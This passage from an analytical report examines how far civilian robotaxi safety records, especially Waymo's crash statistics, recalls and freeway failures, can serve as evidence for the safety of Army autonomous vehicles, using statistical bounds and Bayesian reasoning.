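The Army can learn on a base how to book, maintain and monitor a fleet, and Miller's hope that soldiers will become familiar with autonomy at their home stations is realistic. Edward Mottern, who managed the shuttle project for Robotic Research, argued for starting on bases because they are more controlled than combat. For the same reason, driving success there is evidence about base transport, not tactical driving. A car that crosses Fort Benning for a year without an accident has not had to detect a ditch in tall grass, drive through jamming or decide whether to stop under fire.

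In 2021 the Army had 80 trucks that could follow a leader in convoy but would not stop at stop signs, according to Military Times' *Robot truck convoys the Army's been doing that for years* (2021). Their convoy driving was no reason to send them through a town, and it is the same mistake to assume that commercial software can handle military driving because it drives well in towns.

The supplier's name can also be misleading. In the Forterra team's entry, May Mobility provides the driving software, while Forterra runs the fleet and tracks the vehicles (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Even a perfect record at Fort Benning would therefore be no evidence about AutoDrive, the software Forterra sent to Ukraine.

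## Waymo's crash record as a test of what carries over

The companies at Fort Benning have published little about how often their vehicles crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has published far more, and its results are very good. It does not appear to supply driving software for any Army vehicle, but its record shows the most that anyone can currently prove from civilian driving. If Waymo's 271 million miles on city streets don't answer a question about a military truck, a supplier's three million miles don't answer it either.

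### The published figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They drove about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the cars' crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

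| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

These figures include crashes that other people caused. If 55 fewer serious crashes are a 95 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had three, all in San Francisco and Phoenix.

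To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it is comparing, which excludes freeways. Police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal regulator, so the company raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The serious-injury and airbag figures include no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers.

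Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer together, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent) mainly because the human baselines differ so much. The comparison does not correct for time of day, because the necessary mileage data are not available. It also does not cover winter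 driving, because none of the five cities gets appreciable snow.

### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. They started with the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Many of these reports describe trivial contact, so the researchers read each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

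Only 159 of 736 crashes across all companies passed that test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. Across 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent lower than the human rate by the institute's numbers, and 90 percent lower by Waymo's. Part of the gap is probably because the institute's baseline was the human rate for the whole urban area, not weighted towards the dense districts.

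Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than an alert person. That matters to the Army, whose self-driving trucks would replace trained, though often tired, drivers. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

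An average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen found that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with many emergency calls. Those incidents involved several companies' cars, and most didn't involve a crash, so they don't contradict the crash figures. The conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on ordinary city streets seems solid, because two methods with different weaknesses support it.

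### Faults that crash rates missed

Waymo has also had a series of recalls and investigations since late 2025. It recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software released between 20 August and 5 November of that year, and states that no collisions resulted. Waymo said it had fully installed the fix by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November.

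On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim fix, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. This shrinks the design domain, which a company can do quickly. An Army driver may be ordered to cross a ford, so software that replaces the driver would have to judge the water's depth.

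Waymo's cars had the most trouble on freeways. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to software that sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

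The problem recurred, and on 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

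About a week later the company filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The hand-signal weakness would also matter around road guards on an Army base. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a fix, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

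Federal investigators are also looking at a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, as Palyekar reported for Reuters. The child had minor injuries.

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still go through a series of recalls. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for a particular fault behind a pattern of incidents, and has not historically weighed that fault against a vehicle's overall safety. Many of the faults that led to recalls caused no crash, so they hardly affect the crash rate.

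The freeway trouble is also a rare public test of how well a good record carries over to a new setting. The company, the cars and the metropolitan areas stayed the same, and Waymo had already driven well over 100 million miles. A move from city streets to a tank trail would change far more at once. Collision avoidance seems to have carried over fairly well to freeways, but the ability to recognise a closed lane did not. Waymo could hardly have measured that fault on city streets, which have no freeway ramps or closures.

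### The mathematics of moving a record

Under the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, if a fleet drives n miles without a particular kind of event, such as a serious crash, its rate of such events is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A fleet that drove 100 million miles without an event would therefore have an upper bound of 3 events per 100 million miles. Waymo's record gives a similar bound. Its fleet had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, and for three events the 3 in the formula becomes 7.75, so the bound is 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles.

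That bound applies to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. The military rate is a different average,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each w is the share of military driving in one condition and each r is the event rate in that condition. Civilian miles limit an r only if some of them took place in that condition. If a share v of the n civilian miles did, and produced no event, then r is at most 3/(vn), and the condition adds at most

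w × 3/(vn)

to the military rate. This is the civilian bound, 3/n, multiplied by w/v.

Suppose only 0.1 percent of the imaginary fleet's miles were in heavy dust. That is 100,000 miles, so the upper bound on the event rate in dust is 3 per 100,000 miles. If half of military driving is in dust, dust alone could account for up to 1.5 events per 100,000 miles of military driving, 500 times the civilian bound. In the table, a tenth of military driving is also under jamming, which the civilian fleet never encountered.

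| Condition | Share of civilian miles | Share of military miles | Most it can add to the military rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9% | 40% | 1.2 in 100 million |
| Heavy dust | 0.1% | 50% | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| Jamming | none | 10% | no bound |

If 100 Army trucks each drove 10,000 miles a year, the civilian bound would allow at most one event in about 33 years. Dust alone would raise that limit to 15 events a year. The civilian record sets no limit on the failure rate for miles driven under jamming.

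These are upper limits, not estimates. The trucks may drive in dust as safely as on a clear street, but the 100 million miles cannot show that they do. The Army would need to drive three million miles in dust without an event to show that the event rate in dust is below one per million miles. Twenty trucks each driving 100 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance.

Combinations of conditions make the problem worse, and a supply convoy might drive on gravel in dust and darkness every night. Suppose 30 percent of the imaginary fleet's civilian miles were at night and 1 percent were on gravel. If dust, darkness and gravel occurred independently, the fleet would have driven only 300 miles in all three at once, and the bound for that combination would be one event in 100 miles. Dust and gravel usually occur together, so the real distance would be greater, but still a tiny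 fraction of 100 million miles.

It is also hard to know which conditions to list. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that engineers describe an operating domain in human terms, such as rain or road layout, while a neural network works with arrays of numbers and may divide the world differently. In their example, a network labels street art on a building as a bus. Fog may affect a network less than people expect, and a condition nobody would think to list may affect it more. The event rate could then vary widely within a single row of the table, and the bound for that row would not cover Army driving in, say, dust of a different colour. Ryan and McDermid suggest probing the network to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

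The formula also treats every mile as an independent trial. But the 13 freeway incidents of April and May 2026 happened on only three dates, apparently because several cars with the same software encountered the same closures. A thousand trips past one construction site are closer to one test than to a thousand. Similarly, a truck that has driven the same dusty track for a year has been tested in few of the dust conditions it could face elsewhere. A buyer should therefore ask how many different sites, roads and days the miles include.

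### Software with a good history

Companies often argue that earlier use has proved their software. Kodiak, for instance, cited 3.5 million miles with the same technology when it announced its tracked robot. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in road vehicles, includes a formal version of this argument. It lets a developer use field experience in place of some development evidence if a part is "proven in use". Both the part and the conditions in which it is used must be essentially the same as before.

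For functions whose failure would be most dangerous, the standard also requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, their 271 million miles took about 18 million hours, so Waymo would need more than sixty times as much. A developer who changes the software must also show that the change doesn't matter or restart the count of hours. The Waymo software with the school-bus fault was in use for about 11 weeks. At the fleet's spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, a version used for that long would cover about 42 million miles. If no events occurred, those miles would support a claim of at most one event per 14 million miles.

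The best-known failure of this kind of argument is the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. It reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, and a number in the software grew too large for the space allotted to it. The navigation computer and its backup, which ran the same code, both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Further successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket did not reach such speeds so early in flight.

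Earlier use is therefore better evidence for some parts of a stack than for others. The code that passes messages between computers does much the same job in a city and in a desert, so millions of miles of city driving are good evidence that it will work in a desert. Those miles are weaker evidence for the code that decides whether a shape is a bush, because that job differs between the two places. A supplier that calls a whole stack proven is treating the evidence for both kinds of code as equally strong.

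### Sorting the evidence

| Evidence | Does it carry over? | What the Army still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of computers, sensors and motors | Largely | Heat, vibration, water and dust |
| Development process | Largely | That the same people and procedures produce the military version |
| Test tools | Largely | Models of the ground, the sensors and the enemy |
| Detection of people and vehicles | With checks | Clothing, posture, vegetation, sensor height, unfamiliar vehicles |
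| Crash rates | No | New miles in military conditions |
| Behaviour of other people | No | Local drivers, soldiers and enemies |
| Safety of stopping | No | The threat at each place |

Component reliability carries over well because a computer's chance of breaking down depends on hours of use and stress, and hardly at all on what is in front of the vehicle. If 4,500 robotaxis each run 12 hours a day, they pass a million hours in under three weeks, which is enough to measure quite rare breakdowns. The Army then has to correct for harsher conditions. A common rule of thumb halves the life of electronics for every 10°C rise in temperature, and tests in a heat chamber and on a vibration table can show whether that holds for a given part.

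Waymo's method of building a baseline is a test tool the Army could copy. The Army would compare driverless trucks with crewed ones on the same routes and weight each route by its share of driverless operations. Without the weighting, crewed trucks that mostly take the easy roads would look safer than they are. The Army would also have to apply one definition of a crash to both groups, because the sensors on driverless trucks record every scrape and soldiers may not report theirs.

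Detection needs checks because a crash rate mixes it with other things. For people on foot, the rate can be split into three factors:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a missed detection × chance that a miss injures someone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robotaxi meets somebody in its path once every 1,000 miles, fails to detect one such person in 10,000, and injures half of those it fails to detect. It would injure one person every 20 million miles. If the same software drove a truck near a camp, where people were in the way ten times as often and camouflage and grass made a detection failure 100 times as likely, it would injure one person every 20,000 miles. Waymo's published 93 percent reduction in pedestrian injuries also combines how often people are in the way, how often the software fails to detect them, and how often those failures cause injuries, without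 separating the three.

Splitting up the rate lets the Army measure the chance of a miss by staging a few thousand encounters with soldiers in different clothing, positions and vegetation, instead of driving millions of miles. Civilian tests show which distances, angles and lighting were already difficult, so the Army can stage more trials under those conditions.

Other road users strongly affect Waymo's crash rate. In the IIHS sample, the researchers judged that the robotaxi was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, and in 28 it was standing still. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's own data, and in the institute's two-vehicle cases another driver had nearly always run into the robotaxi. The rate therefore depends on how closely people in Phoenix or Los Angeles follow the car in front. Drivers in another country may follow more closely,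 or keep well away from a military convoy. The civilian rate could overstate or understate the crash risk for military vehicles there, and it is useless where an enemy is trying to cause a collision.

Waymo's crash record also benefits from its cars stopping on streets where it is usually safe to stop. The Army can't assume that benefit for a truck under fire.

### How much testing a good record can save

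A supplier could fairly object that this treats a good record over 271 million miles as worthless outside the conditions in which it was earned. A company that has built a very safe robotaxi has shown that it can find and fix faults, so its next product is more likely to be good than a beginner's. The Army should therefore start with a more favourable estimate of that product's safety and need less new testing to confirm it.

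The argument is sound, and probability theory can show how much testing it saves. Suppose the software may have a hidden fault that causes a failure in dust once every 1,000 miles on average. An engineer impressed by the civilian record puts the chance of such a fault at 10 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 50. After m miles in dust without a failure, each of them should update the odds by the rule

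new odds = old odds × e^(−m/1,000)

The first engineer needs 3,000 clean miles before the chance of the fault falls to about half a percent, while the sceptic needs 5,200. The good record therefore reduces the testing by a worthwhile 2,200 miles, or about 40 percent.

The same percentage is far less useful for rare faults. If the fault causes a failure once every million miles, the first engineer needs three million clean miles and the sceptic 5.2 million, and no Army trial is likely to cover either distance. After a 10,000-mile trial without a failure, the first engineer's estimate would have fallen only from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The conclusion about rare faults would still depend almost entirely on the starting estimate, and therefore on how closely the old conditions resemble the new ones.

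Waymo's history helps show when a favourable starting estimate is justified. Its injury crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, so its record in one city has been a good predictor of its record in the next. Teoh and colleagues find their result consistent with studies from 2017 and 2024, and take this as a sign that the company has maintained its level of safety while expanding. But the record was a poor predictor of how the cars would handle closed lanes on freeways. A record like Waymo's would justify a favourable starting estimate for paved roads on a base, provided the supplier uses the same stack there. It should hardly change the estimate for open country, and it provides almost no evidence about failures that an enemy tries to cause.

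A good civilian record is probably most useful for deciding where to test. The Army can concentrate its test miles on conditions that are common in military driving but rare in the supplier's data, where w/v is highest. It does not need to spend months confirming that a well-proven stack can follow a paved road in daylight.

To do that, the Army has to know how many miles the supplier has driven in each condition. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. The researchers want regulators to require mileage by month, location and mode of operation. The Army can demand more in its contracts by requiring separate totals for dust, darkness, gravel, snow and lost satellite signals. Self-driving vehicles already record most of the data needed, so a supplier should be able to produce these totals fairly cheaply.
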